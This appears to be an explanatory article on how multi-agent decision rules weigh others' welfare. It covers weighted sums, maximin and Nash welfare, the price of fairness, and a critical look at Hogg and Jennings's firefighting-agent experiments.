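# Comparing Social Decision Functions for Agents: How Weighing and Combining Others' Welfare Affects Multi-Agent Performance

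## What is a sociable decision function?

A social decision function is a rule an agent uses to score its options, counting the welfare of others as well as its own. An agent is anything that observes its environment and chooses among actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. The environment is the agent's surroundings, including payoffs, resources and other agents. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome serves an agent, and the textbook rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility for itself. This works well for an agent alone, but when several agents each pursue their own payoff, they may exhaust a resource they share or leave undone a job that would have benefited them all.

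Computer scientists took up the problem in the 1990s. In *Socially Rational Agents*, Hogg and Jennings (1997) called the usual decision function solipsistic and proposed one that balances an individual's needs against those of the whole system. They drew the formula from welfare economics, which had studied for much longer how to combine many people's gains and losses into one number.

### Social dilemmas and two yardsticks

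The case for counting others' welfare is clearest in a social dilemma. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives the classic definition: each individual gets a higher payoff by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if all defect. The smallest example is the donation game, which *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) describes as a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players decides whether to give up c so that the other gains b, where b is larger than c. Refusing always leaves a player better off by c, so two self-interested players both refuse and get 0 each, although they would get b − c each if both donated.

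Games that unfold over many steps need a looser definition of a social dilemma, because cooperation in them is a whole course of behaviour. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du et al., 2025) requires that the group's total reward be higher whenever an agent cooperates, that everyone prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and that each agent do better by defecting in at least one situation. Dawes's definition is stricter because it requires that agents do better by defecting in every situation. If a polluted river is worth cleaning alone, but not when enough neighbours already clean it, it could meet the 2025 definition but would not meet Dawes's.

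Two yardsticks recur in experiments on such games. Group return is the total payoff of all agents over an episode, meaning one play of the game from start to finish. The equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For N agents with payoffs R_1 to R_N:

E = 1 − (Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j|) / (2N Σ_i R_i)

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, introduced both measures for simulated apple harvesters, arguing that no single number can track a group whose members have mixed motives. They divide the group return by the length of the episode, which doesn't change any ranking when episodes are equally long. Hughes and colleagues (2018) also used both measures in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference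 Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still reports them.

A donation game with b = 6 and c = 4, in which each player starts with 10 units, shows why one measure is not enough.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Group return | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 12 and 12 | 24 | 1 |
| Only one pays | 6 and 16 | 22 | 0.77 |
| Neither pays | 10 and 10 | 20 | 1 |

The equality score is the same whether both players cooperate or neither does. Group return distinguishes these outcomes, but it also ranks cooperation by only one player above mutual refusal, even though that player loses 4 units. Using equality alone can be even more misleading. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a pair of agents who bear costs of 1 and 2 with a pair who bear costs of 3 and 3. The Gini coefficient favours the second pair, although both agents are worse off.

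The formula also behaves oddly in extreme cases. Without the starting 10 units, the one-sided outcome would score −1.5, and mutual refusal would have no score because its total is zero. When one agent takes everything, the score is 1/N, which is 1/2 in a group of two and approaches 0 only in large groups.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Most of the functions in this literature descend from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) he defended a ranking of social outcomes by a weighted sum of the members' utilities, W = Σ α_i u_i. Hogg and Jennings (1999), in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, turned this into a rule for a single agent i that is considering an action a:

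W_i(a) = λ_i u_i(a) + λ_soc Σ u_k(a)

The sum runs over all the other agents k. Each u_k is agent i's own estimate of agent k's utility function, since an agent rarely knows another's. λ_i is the weight on agent i's own utility, and λ_soc is the weight on each other agent's utility. The sociability weight is the ratio λ_soc/λ_i, the weight on each other agent relative to oneself. In a group of six, an agent with both weights set to 0.5 values each of the five others as much as itself, so together they get five times the weight it gives itself. Hogg and Jennings thought the computation needed to estimate the others' utilities was feasible among tens of agents, but expected that among hundreds an agent would have to leave some acquaintances out of the sum.

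Why a sum, though? Harsanyi's answer was a theorem, whose exact conditions Greaves (2016), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out. Take a fixed population and a finite set of outcomes, and consider lotteries, that is, assignments of probabilities to those outcomes. Assume that:

- the overall ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory;
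- each individual's ranking obeys them too;
- a lottery that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and strictly better overall if it is strictly better for someone (the Pareto condition).

Then some choice of utility scale for each individual makes the overall ranking a plain sum of individual utilities. This is roughly because expected utility is linear in the probabilities. By the Pareto condition, two lotteries that are equally good for every individual are equally good overall, so the overall score depends only on the individual scores. A linear quantity that depends only on other linear quantities must be a weighted sum of them. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied several sound ones.

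The theorem does not determine the weights. Expected utility theory fixes a person's utility only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, so one can double every number on someone's scale, halve that person's weight, and get the same ranking. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the utility scales carry meaning. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) attributes this to the unit of comparison, since many units are valid and each yields its own set of weights. The Pareto condition does rule out weights of zero or below. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports neither a purely selfish agent, which is indifferent when everyone else gains and it loses nothing, nor a purely selfless one.

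Hogg and Jennings avoided this difficulty by assuming a common unit of utility. Their agents all fought fires and measured utility by land lost. A delivery robot and a hospital scheduler would have no such unit, so a designer who gave them "equal weights" would be making a value judgement about how much a late parcel matters compared with a late operation.

Some critics also doubt the premise that an impartial ranking must obey expected utility theory. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that utilities derived from rankings of lotteries need not measure well-being, so a sum of them may not be utilitarian. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory gave it one. This dispute matters less for designing artificial agents than the missing weights do, because a designer can stipulate what an agent's utility measures but must still decide how much each individual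 counts.

### When an agent asks for help

In Hogg and Jennings's simulation, each agent commands a few bulldozers in its own region of a park and can ask to borrow bulldozers from another agent. Suppose borrowing one bulldozer would save the borrower 6 units of land and give the lender an expected loss of 4, for example because there is a 40 per cent chance of a fire that would burn 10 more units if the lender had one fewer bulldozer. If leaving the bulldozer where it is scores 0 and the lender is sure to agree, asking scores 6λ_i − 4λ_soc. Hogg and Jennings used five settings of the weights.

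| Own : other | Their name for it | Score of asking | Asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | Selfish | 6 | Yes |
| 0.75 : 0.25 | Selfish tendency | 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 | Yes |
| 0.5 : 0.5 | Balanced | 3 − 2 = 1 | Yes |
| 0.25 : 0.75 | Social tendency | 1.5 − 3 = −1.5 | No |
| 0 : 1 | Selfless | −4 | No |

In general, an agent that would gain G at a loss of L to the lender asks only if λ_i G exceeds λ_soc L, which is to say only if

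G / L > λ_soc / λ_i

Here G/L is 1.5, and the five thresholds are 0, 1/3, 1, 3 and infinity. The two most sociable borrowers would turn down the loan, even though it would leave the two agents 2 units better off in total. The selfish borrower makes the opposite mistake, since it would ask for a loan even if it gained 1 and the lender lost 4. The threshold matches the group's interest only when the weights are equal.

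Hogg and Jennings's agents also allow for the chance of a refusal and the time lost in waiting. If the lender agrees with probability p, and the borrower loses d to delay whatever the reply, asking is worthwhile only if G exceeds (λ_soc/λ_i)L + d/p. With an even chance of refusal and a delay worth 1 unit, the balanced borrower becomes indifferent about asking.

The lender also faces the donation game, since lending means losing 4 so that the borrower gains 6. By the same formula, it agrees only if G/L exceeds λ_i/λ_soc, the reciprocal of the borrower's threshold. Suppose both belong to a uniform population, where everyone uses the same weights. At 0.75 : 0.25, the borrower asks, but the lender refuses because it requires the gain to be more than three times its loss. At 0.25 : 0.75, the lender would agree, but the borrower never asks because it now has that same requirement. The bulldozer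 is not lent in either group. Considerate agents can therefore miss a useful exchange just as selfish ones can, and with these two rules only equal weights allow every loan that raises the group return.

### Weight and form

Calling an agent more or less sociable conflates how much weight it gives others with how it combines everyone's utilities. A weighted sum is only one way to combine them. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) separate the two choices in the learning agents of *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*. One parameter sets the strength of an agent's social concern, which can take the form of a bonus for the others' average payoff, a fixed blend of its own payoff and theirs, or a penalty on the gaps between payoffs.

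For example, an agent might choose between an outcome that gives it 2 and its neighbour 10, and one that gives each of them 5. An equally weighted sum ranks the first outcome higher, 12 to 10, while maximin, which considers only the worst-off agent, ranks the second higher, 5 to 2. Both rules treat the two agents alike. But an agent could also choose the even split out of self-interest. If it uses a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1, it chooses the even split whenever its own weight exceeds 0.625. An observer who sees only the choice therefore cannot tell whether the agent cares about the worst-off or gives itself more weight, at least when the agent is the one who would come off worst.

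### Four places for a welfare function

A welfare function, the formula that combines everyone's utilities into one number, can also enter an experiment at four points. Hogg and Jennings have the agent use it to choose at run time. The agent computes W_i for each option when a decision arises, so it needs an estimate at that moment of what others stand to gain or lose.

Most recent work on learning agents puts the weight on others' welfare in the training reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually learns which behaviour brings it the most reward, and the designer can include other agents' payoffs in that reward. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine test environments, train agents on their own payoff alone, on one common reward, and on mixtures. Reward exchange is one such mixture, in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and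 divides the rest equally among the n − 1 others. This share cannot be read as a weight in the run-time formula. In a group of six, an agent that keeps half its reward gives each of the others a tenth, so the sociability weight is 1/5, whereas Hogg and Jennings's 0.5 : 0.5 gives 1.

Once trained, the agent follows the behaviour it has learned and does not need to compute anyone's welfare, so the problem of knowing others' utilities arises only during training. Mohamed and colleagues have each agent learn a model of its own reward and use it to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees happen to them. If the agents value different things, the model instead estimates what the observing agent would have received in the other's place.

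Hall and colleagues consider a third place for such a function, the objective of a central planner. Their example is a grid operator that has to cut the output of several solar producers. The operator might minimise the total cut, minimise the largest single cut, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of what each producer may still deliver. The producers make no choices, so their motives are not at issue. Hall and colleagues say the choice among such rules depends on which axioms the designer accepts and what the designer can compare between people.

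Finally, experimenters use welfare functions to score the group. Group return is one such function, the utilitarian sum, which a researcher computes after a run whether or not any agent took account of it. Willis and colleagues use it to judge agents trained with different shares of reward exchange. Mohamed and colleagues use both group return and Nash welfare (the product of everyone's utility), because they found that the most productive set-ups often left one agent with almost nothing.

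Confusing these places leads to wrong conclusions. If agents are trained on the group's total reward and also scored by it, a poor result is not evidence that they had too little concern for one another, because they were already rewarded for the group's total. The problem is more likely to be in the learning. Willis and colleagues warn that a shared reward can produce "lazy" agents, because it is hard to work out whose action earned it. If agents trained only on their own payoffs achieve a high group return, that suggests the environment was not much of a dilemma.

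### Preferences that depend on other preferences

All these functions assume that each agent's own utility is fixed before the agent considers anyone else's. Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, reject that assumption. In their example, one agent chooses the model of a car and another chooses the colour. The first may prefer a convertible if the second prefers red, and a sedan if the second prefers green.

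They write preferences as shares that add up to one and prove that, under their axioms, the shares combine by the multiplication rule of probability. Suppose the second agent's preference is 0.6 for red and 0.4 for green, and the first agent's preference for a convertible over a sedan is 0.9 given red and 0.2 given green. The first agent's overall preference for the convertible is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the second agent's preference for red drops to 0.3, the first agent's preference for the convertible falls to 0.41, and it prefers the sedan. In a weighted sum, the same change would alter u_k but not u_i.

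One axiom of this approach forbids anyone to impose a welfare function on the group from outside, so any group preference has to come from the members' conditional preferences. Another requires that no member always has to sacrifice its own welfare for the group's. The designer must state what an agent would prefer under each combination of preferences the others might have. With ten other agents and two options each, there can be 1,024 cases.

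## How do the main welfare functions differ?

For n agents with utilities u_1 to u_n, four welfare functions recur in comparisons of social decision functions:

- The utilitarian sum is u_1 + u_2 + … + u_n. Dividing it by n gives the average, which ranks options in the same order.
- Maximin is the smallest of the n utilities. It treats (1, 2, 2) and (1, 10, 10) as equally good. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the second-smallest utilities, then the third-smallest, and so on.
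- Nash welfare is the product u_1 × u_2 × … × u_n. Its nth root (the geometric mean) and its logarithm give the same ranking. Engineers call an allocation that maximises it proportionally fair.
- The generalised Gini function sorts the utilities from smallest, u_(1), to largest, u_(n), and computes w_1 u_(1) + … + w_n u_(n), where no weight is larger than the one before it. Equal weights give the sum, and putting all the weight on w_1 gives maximin.

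A further family, the p-means, links the sum, Nash welfare and maximin. For positive utilities, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define it as

W_p = ((u_1^p + … + u_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean of the agents' utilities is their average at p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the smallest utility as p falls towards minus infinity. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) uses the same family with an inequality-aversion parameter α, which equals 1 − p.

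### Three allocations

Suppose three agents can have one of three allocations.

| Allocation | Utilities of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 1 | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| B | 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 |
| C | 9, 7, 4 | 20 | 4 | 252 |

The sum ranks A first, maximin ranks B first, and Nash welfare ranks C first, so three agents that each used a different function would propose three different allocations.

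Moving from C to A gives agents 1 and 2 a total of four units and takes three from agent 3, so the sum rises. Nash welfare depends on proportional changes. Agent 1 gains 11 per cent and agent 2 gains 43 per cent, but agent 3 loses 75 per cent, so Nash welfare falls. If the agents could also have any mixture of two allocations, the Nash choice would be the one from which no move makes these percentage changes add up to more than zero. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) uses this condition to define proportional fairness.

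The functions also respond differently to a transfer. Moving 2 units from agent 1 to agent 3 in allocation A leaves the sum at 21 but raises the product from 100 to 240. The Pigou-Dalton principle requires welfare to rise whenever a better-off agent gives a worse-off one less than the gap between them. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that every p-mean with p below 1 satisfies it. At the maximin end, the principle holds only with the leximin tie-break, because plain maximin ignores a transfer between two agents who are both better off than the worst-off.

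The allocation that a fairness-based function favours depends on its parameters. In this example, the p-mean ranks A first when p is above about 0.78, C first when p is between about −0.87 and 0.78, and B first when p is below about −0.87. The generalised Gini function ranks A first with equal weights, C first with weights in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 (55 against 54 for each of the others), and B first with weights in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1 (36 against 35 for C and 33 for A).

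Researchers who report group return and the equality score can combine them into a generalised Gini function by multiplying the average payoff by the equality score. For three agents, the weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Unlike the equality score alone, this product always rises when one agent gains and nobody loses.

### Which comparisons does each function need?

Suppose we record agent 3's utility in a unit one-third the size. The allocations stay the same, but agent 3's numbers triple, so A becomes (10, 10, 3), B becomes (6, 6, 18) and C becomes (9, 7, 12). The sum now ranks B first, with 30 against 28 for C and 23 for A. Maximin now ranks C first, because its smallest utility is 7, against 6 in B and 3 in A. Nash welfare still ranks C first, because all three products triple.

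Other changes to the numbers affect the functions differently:

| Change to the numbers | Sum | Maximin | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Triple agent 3's utilities | B | C | C |
| Add 20 to agent 3's utilities | A | A | A |
| Add 20 to everyone's utilities | A | B | A |
| Take the square root of every utility | C | B | C |

The sum of utilities depends on the size of one agent's gain relative to another's, but not on where each agent's scale starts. Adding 20 to one agent's utility for every option therefore does not change which option has the highest sum. Maximin requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much, so taking the square root of every agent's utility does not change which option it selects. Nash welfare depends on where each agent's zero is set, but not on the unit used to measure each agent's utility.

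Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025), in *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, turn this into a procedure for designers: decide which comparisons between agents are justified, then use a function that requires no others. They assume that an outcome better for everyone ranks higher, and that the ranking of two outcomes depends only on the utilities in those two. Most of their results collect theorems that social choice theorists had already proved. They state them for costs, and for utilities they become:

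| What a designer can compare between agents | Function that follows |
|---|---|
| Levels only (who is worse off, but not by how much) | Maximin |
| Gains only (a common unit, but separate zeros) | Weighted sum |
| Both levels and gains | Average plus a term that depends on how utilities spread around it |
| Neither | None, or Nash welfare if there is a fixed fallback outcome |

The result for maximin also needs a mild equity condition, since a rule that ranked outcomes by the best-off agent's welfare would use the same information. For the sum, requiring agents to be interchangeable makes all the weights equal. This result goes beyond Harsanyi's theorem only because it assumes a common unit of welfare.

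When utilities can be compared in more ways, more welfare functions are permitted, so the designer has more to decide. If both levels and gains are comparable, one permitted function is (1 − γ) times the average plus γ times the smallest utility. In the example, it ranks A first if γ is below 0.1, C if γ is between 0.1 and 0.25, and B if γ is higher. The theorem does not fix γ, so the designer must choose it. The generalised Gini function is also permitted, and the designer must choose its weights too. The p-means between the average and the minimum also need a meaningful zero, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility can change how these functions rank the options.

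The fallback outcome supplies that zero for Nash welfare. If agents multiply their gains over a fallback, adding 20 to all of someone's utilities also adds 20 to their fallback utility, so their gains stay the same. Without a fallback, the product can rank a worse outcome higher. Utilities of −2 and −3 have a product of 6, which would outrank utilities of 1 and 2, whose product is 2.

Shilov and colleagues use irrigation as an example where neither levels nor gains are comparable, because the value of water varies with crop, season and rainfall in ways that a regulator can't measure. They treat receiving no water as the fallback and raise each farmer's gain to the power of their water rights. Maximising the product of these terms divides the water in proportion to the rights, as many places already do.

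A simple calculation shows how much depends on the choice of function. In this example, three farmers have equal rights to 66 units of water and get benefits of 1, 2 and 3 per unit, respectively.

| Function | Water | Benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0, 0, 66 | 0, 0, 198 | 198 |
| Maximin | 36, 18, 12 | 36, 36, 36 | 108 |
| Nash welfare | 22, 22, 22 | 22, 44, 66 | 132 |

If the regulator has misjudged how productive each farmer is, the Nash division stays the same. The maximin division will be wrong, and a regulator who maximizes the sum may send all the water to the wrong farm.

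The level of comparability also limits what an experimenter can report. Shilov and colleagues show that when agents share a unit but not a zero, only ratios of differences in the sum are meaningful. An experimenter can then report that one policy improves on the baseline twice as much as another, but not that group return rose by 20 per cent, because moving one agent's zero changes the percentage.

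### When do the functions agree?

An experiment can distinguish two welfare functions only if they rank its options differently. If one option is best for every agent, all the functions above rank it first. In the earlier donation game, where each player starts with 10 units, mutual donation has the highest sum, minimum and product. The functions disagree only on the other outcomes. The sum ranks a one-sided donation above mutual refusal, while maximin ranks it below (a minimum of 6 against 10), as does Nash welfare (a product of 96 against 100). A run in which both players always donate gives no information about which of these functions they use.

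The functions can all prefer one allocation to another even when it leaves an agent worse off. For example, a new allocation D gives the agents 5, 8 and 8. Agent 1 does much worse in D than in C, but the sum (21 to 20), minimum (5 to 4) and product (320 to 252) are all higher. One can check for such cases by sorting each option's utilities from smallest to largest and keeping a running total, which gives 5, 13 and 21 for D and 4, 11 and 20 for C. If one option's total is at least as high as the other's at every step, a condition economists call generalised Lorenz dominance, every function in this section ranks that option at least as high. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A's running total starts lower (1 to 6) but ends higher (21 to 18).

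How much the functions disagree in practice depends on the environment. Kim and colleagues looked for small sets of policies that would work well for every p from minus infinity to 1. They scored each set at the p where it did worst, as a fraction of the best value they could achieve at that p. One environment came from an Indian maternal health programme where health workers can phone only a few enrolled mothers each week. A single policy scored 0.92 there, while randomly drawn policies averaged 0.48, so an observer could hardly tell from welfare scores alone which p the single policy was designed for.

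In a simulated taxi problem, where a driver who can carry one passenger at a time serves four routes, a single policy scored only 0.66. In a simulation of aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, the score was 0.71 with one search method and 0.89 with another. Small differences in such scores should be treated with caution. In the taxi problem, a set of eight policies scored 0.87, lower than the 0.97 for a set of three. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to randomness in learning and the difficulty of finding exact optima.

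### The price of fairness

Where the functions disagree, maximin and Nash welfare give up some of the total. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, studied how large this loss can be. They define the price of fairness as

1 − (total under the fair allocation) / (largest possible total)

In the first example, choosing C over A lowers the total by 1/21, or 5 per cent, and choosing B over A lowers it by 3/21, or 14 per cent.

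Their bounds hold for any allocation problem that meets a few conditions. Utilities cannot be negative, and the highest utility an agent could ever get must be the same for all. The set of achievable utilities must also be bounded, include its boundary and be convex, which means that any mixture of two achievable outcomes is achievable too. For n agents, the price is then at most

- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for maximin;
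- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness.

The maximin bound is exact for every group size n. Cao and colleagues showed that the proportional fairness bound is exact only when n is a perfect square, and found the true maximum for other group sizes.

| Agents | Maximin | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% | 16.7% |
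| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% | 46.7% |

Bertsimas and colleagues show how the losses arise with a small network, a line of links that each have a capacity of 1. Short-distance users each need one link of their own, and long-distance users need every link at once. With two links, two short-distance users and one long-distance user, the largest possible total is 2, which leaves nothing for the long-distance user. Maximin gives each user 1/2, for a total of 1.5 and a loss of 25 per cent. Nash welfare gives the short-distance users 2/3 each and the long-distance user 1/3, for a total of 5/3 and a loss of 16.7 per cent. Each loss is the largest possible under its rule for three agents.

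The maximin formula follows from the same network. With y links, y short-distance users and n − y long-distance users, the largest total is y. Maximin gives everyone 1/(n − y + 1), so it keeps a fraction n/(y(n − y + 1)) of that total. This fraction is smallest at y = (n + 1)/2, where it equals 4n/(n + 1)². That value of y is a whole number only when n is odd, but the bound for even n is exact in other problems.

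In the worst case, the share of the total that remains shrinks with the number of agents, n, roughly in proportion to 1/√n under Nash welfare and 1/n under maximin. In an experiment with two agents that meets these conditions, the loss under Nash welfare can't exceed 6.7 per cent of the total. Real losses can be far lower, and Cao and colleagues cite work on kidney exchange that found only a small loss.

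The limit doesn't apply to the three farmers because the most each could get differs: 66, 132 and 198. Nash welfare reduced their total benefit by a third, twice the limit for three agents. Cao and colleagues found that the worst-case loss is greatest when one agent could gain a great deal and all the others very little. Rescaling everyone's utility to the same maximum would restore the condition. They accept this when utilities only express preferences, but not when the units carry meaning, as with years of life gained from a transplant. Even when utilities only express preferences, adding them up after rescaling amounts to deciding how to compare the agents.

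Convexity is just as important to the bound, which is 11.1 per cent for two agents. Suppose the only options for two agents are (10, 4), (4, 10) and (5, 5). Maximin picks (5, 5) and gives up 4 of the 14 available units, a loss of 29 per cent. Bertsimas and colleagues note that choosing at random between options makes the set of expected utilities convex. A coin flip between (10, 4) and (4, 10) gives each agent 7 on average, which removes the loss, although one agent still gets 4 each time.

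### Fair on average or fair in each episode

Whether that coin flip counts as fair depends on when one takes the average. Fan and colleagues illustrate this by comparing a policy that gives everything to one agent at random with one that gives both agents slightly less than half. In a version with larger numbers, policy R gives 10 to one agent, chosen with equal probability, and 0 to the other, while policy S always gives both agents 4.

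| Policy | Nash welfare of the average payoffs | Average of the Nash welfare in each episode |
|---|---|---|
| R | √(5 × 5) = 5 | (0 + 0)/2 = 0 |
| S | √(4 × 4) = 4 | 4 |

Averaging the payoffs before applying the function favours R, while applying the function in each episode before averaging favours S. Maximin gives the same four numbers. The sum gives 10 for R and 8 for S in either order. A welfare function is concave if it scores a mixture of two outcomes at least as high as the corresponding mixture of their scores. For any such function, Jensen's inequality implies that the average welfare over episodes never exceeds the welfare of the average payoffs. Nash welfare in its geometric-mean form, maximin and the generalised Gini function are all concave.

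Neither order amounts to a weighted sum of expected utilities, so each must break at least one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Applying the function in each episode violates the Pareto condition, because it ranks S above R even though both agents expect 5 from R and only 4 from S. Averaging first avoids this but breaks the axioms of expected utility theory. It scores (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 0 each, so under those axioms a coin flip between them should also score 0, but the coin flip scores 5.

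Kim and colleagues recommend applying the function in each episode when the result of a single run matters most, and averaging across episodes first when a policy will run many times and its rewards accumulate. For example, a patient who gets no treatment gains nothing from a fair average over other patients, but someone who misses dessert today may well get the next one. In their tests, they apply the function in each episode for the taxi problem and average first for the disaster and healthcare problems. This may partly explain why the functions' results differ more in the taxi problem.

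Where an episode ends also affects the result. Over an episode of two rounds, policy S gives each agent 8. If policy R flips a new coin each round, it gives both agents 10 half the time and otherwise gives one agent 20 and the other nothing. The average Nash welfare is 8 for S and 5 for R. A policy that takes turns does better than both because it gives each agent 10 every time, but it has to remember who won the last round. Standard reinforcement learning produces policies that respond only to the current state, and Fan and colleagues show that such policies can fall far short of the best average Nash welfare because they lack this memory.

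Applying Nash welfare in each episode also makes the optimisation much harder. Fan and colleagues prove this with a case in which items arrive one at a time and the agent must give each to one of several users. This is equivalent to dividing indivisible goods to maximise Nash welfare, and no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum for that problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. When Nash welfare is applied to average payoffs instead, efficient methods can find the best policy in environments small enough to list every state. So if an agent trained on Nash welfare in each episode scores poorly, the cause may be that training failed to find a good policy, rather than the welfare function itself.

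## What did the first comparisons find?

Hogg and Jennings tested their weighted sum in Phoenix, the firefighting simulation used in the earlier loan example. Its six agents, called firebosses, used the five pairs of weights from that example, from selfish (1 : 0) to selfless (0 : 1). Each agent's utility depended on how much land burned in its own region, and the researchers scored the group by the land lost in the whole park.

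The experiments varied the pressure on the agents by changing how many bulldozers each fireboss had (one, two or three) and how quickly it made decisions (slowly, at medium speed or fast). A fireboss never needed more than three bulldozers for a single fire. Each run had between two and six fires, and the simulation randomly set when and where they started, how large they were and how the wind blew. Every result was an average over 12 runs.

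A fireboss could predict how a fire would spread, but it had to guess whether another fireboss also had a fire and whether it would lend a bulldozer. All the agents started with the same estimate of how likely a request was to succeed, and they revised it as replies came in. The fire kept burning while a fireboss asked for a bulldozer and waited for it to arrive.

Hogg and Jennings set out six hypotheses, three about uniform populations and three about mixed ones.

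| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish-tendency agents do worse as bulldozers become scarce | Confirmed |
| Balanced, social-tendency and selfless agents suffer less from scarcity | Mostly confirmed, but social-tendency agents did very badly individually |
| Balanced agents achieve the best result for the whole park | Confirmed |
| Selfless agents do rapidly worse as selfish agents join the group | Confirmed |
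| Balanced agents withstand selfish agents | They also did worse, but declined more slowly |
| Some mixture of selfish and sociable agents beats a uniform group of either type | Found when a few selfish agents joined selfless ones |

### When all agents use the same weights

With few bulldozers, selfish agents wasted time asking for help that other selfish agents would never give, sometimes with fires they could have handled alone. Agents with a selfish tendency did somewhat better because they asked only when an extra bulldozer would make a noticeable difference. As a group, selfless agents lost less land than either type because they seldom delayed to ask for help, but they lost more than balanced or social-tendency agents because they left useful bulldozers idle in other regions.

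When each agent had plenty of bulldozers, the differences shrank because a fireboss could usually manage alone. Hogg and Jennings report that changing the speed of decisions gave similar results, but they left those figures out for lack of space.

The selfless agents do not quite behave as the formula implies. Hogg and Jennings define them as agents that never ask for help, and an agent that puts no weight on its own losses would have no reason to ask. But in explaining the results, Hogg and Jennings say that these agents do ask when they have no bulldozers.

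The size and reliability of the differences are also hard to judge. Hogg and Jennings write that averaging over 12 runs gives statistically significant results, but they describe no test and report no error bars. One run could have three times as many fires as another, so land losses probably varied widely between runs.

### The balanced agents' head start

The balanced agents succeeded partly because of how the experiment was scored. An agent with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 ranks its options by half the sum of everyone's utility. The researchers scored the group by the total land lost, which is the same sum with a minus sign. If its estimates are correct, a balanced agent facing a single decision therefore picks the option with the best expected score. A selfish agent can match it only when the option that is best for itself is also best for the park.

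This advantage can disappear when the estimates are wrong. Suppose every agent believes that a lender loses twice as much from a loan as it really does. A balanced borrower would then pass up a loan that gains it 6 units and loses the lender 4, because it would estimate the loss at 8. An agent that gave others half as much weight as itself would count that loss as 4 and ask for the loan, which would leave the group 2 units better off.

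Balanced agents can also do worse because they take longer to decide. Estimating what five other firebosses stand to lose takes longer than estimating one's own loss, and the fire spreads in the meantime. A refused request wastes more time. Also, six agents that each choose what seems best to them may not arrive at the best joint plan. For instance, two firebosses might both ask the same neighbour for its only spare bulldozer when another neighbour also has one to spare.

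The experiment therefore tested whether errors, delays and refusals in Phoenix were large enough to cancel the head start, and they were not. This finding is narrower than "balanced agents perform best", and it depends on how the researchers scored the groups. If they had scored each group by its worst-hit region, agents using maximin would have had the head start.

### The puzzle of the social-tendency agents

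Hogg and Jennings were surprised that agents with a social tendency (0.25 : 0.75) did very badly individually when bulldozers were scarce. They explain that under scarcity an extra bulldozer becomes so valuable that it outweighs an agent's concern for others. The agents therefore ask for help, their neighbours refuse because they would lose too much by lending, and the fire grows during the delay.

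This explanation is hard to reconcile with the weighted sum, although Hogg and Jennings do not raise the problem. By the asking threshold, a social-tendency borrower asks only if its gain is more than three times the lender's loss. A lender with the same weights agrees if the borrower's gain is more than a third of its own loss. If both make the same estimates, the lender grants every request the borrower makes. Scarcity changes the gains and losses, but not the thresholds. Social-tendency agents should therefore ask less and lend more than balanced agents.

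Refusals could still occur if the two agents disagree about the lender's loss, perhaps because the lender has a fire that the borrower does not know about. Suppose the borrower puts the loss at 10 units, the lender knows it would be 100, and both agree on the borrower's gain. Ignoring the cost of delay, the thresholds would be:

| Own : other | Borrower asks if its gain exceeds | Lender agrees if the gain exceeds | Gains that lead to a refusal |
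|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 : 0.25 | 3.3 | 300 | 3.3 to 300 |
| 0.5 : 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 10 to 100 |
| 0.25 : 0.75 | 30 | 33.3 | 30 to 33.3 |

Even with this misunderstanding, social-tendency agents would have the fewest refusals. The formula predicts frequent requests and frequent refusals for agents with a selfish tendency.

The formula allows two other ways for social-tendency agents to lose land. As borrowers, they pass up some loans that would reduce the total loss. As lenders, they may give up a bulldozer they need themselves. In the example above, a lender with a fire of its own would lend a bulldozer to save the borrower 40 units and lose 100 itself. If each agent had only one bulldozer, the lender would have none left for its own fire. Counts of requests, refusals and loans would show which of these happened, but Hogg and Jennings report only land lost.

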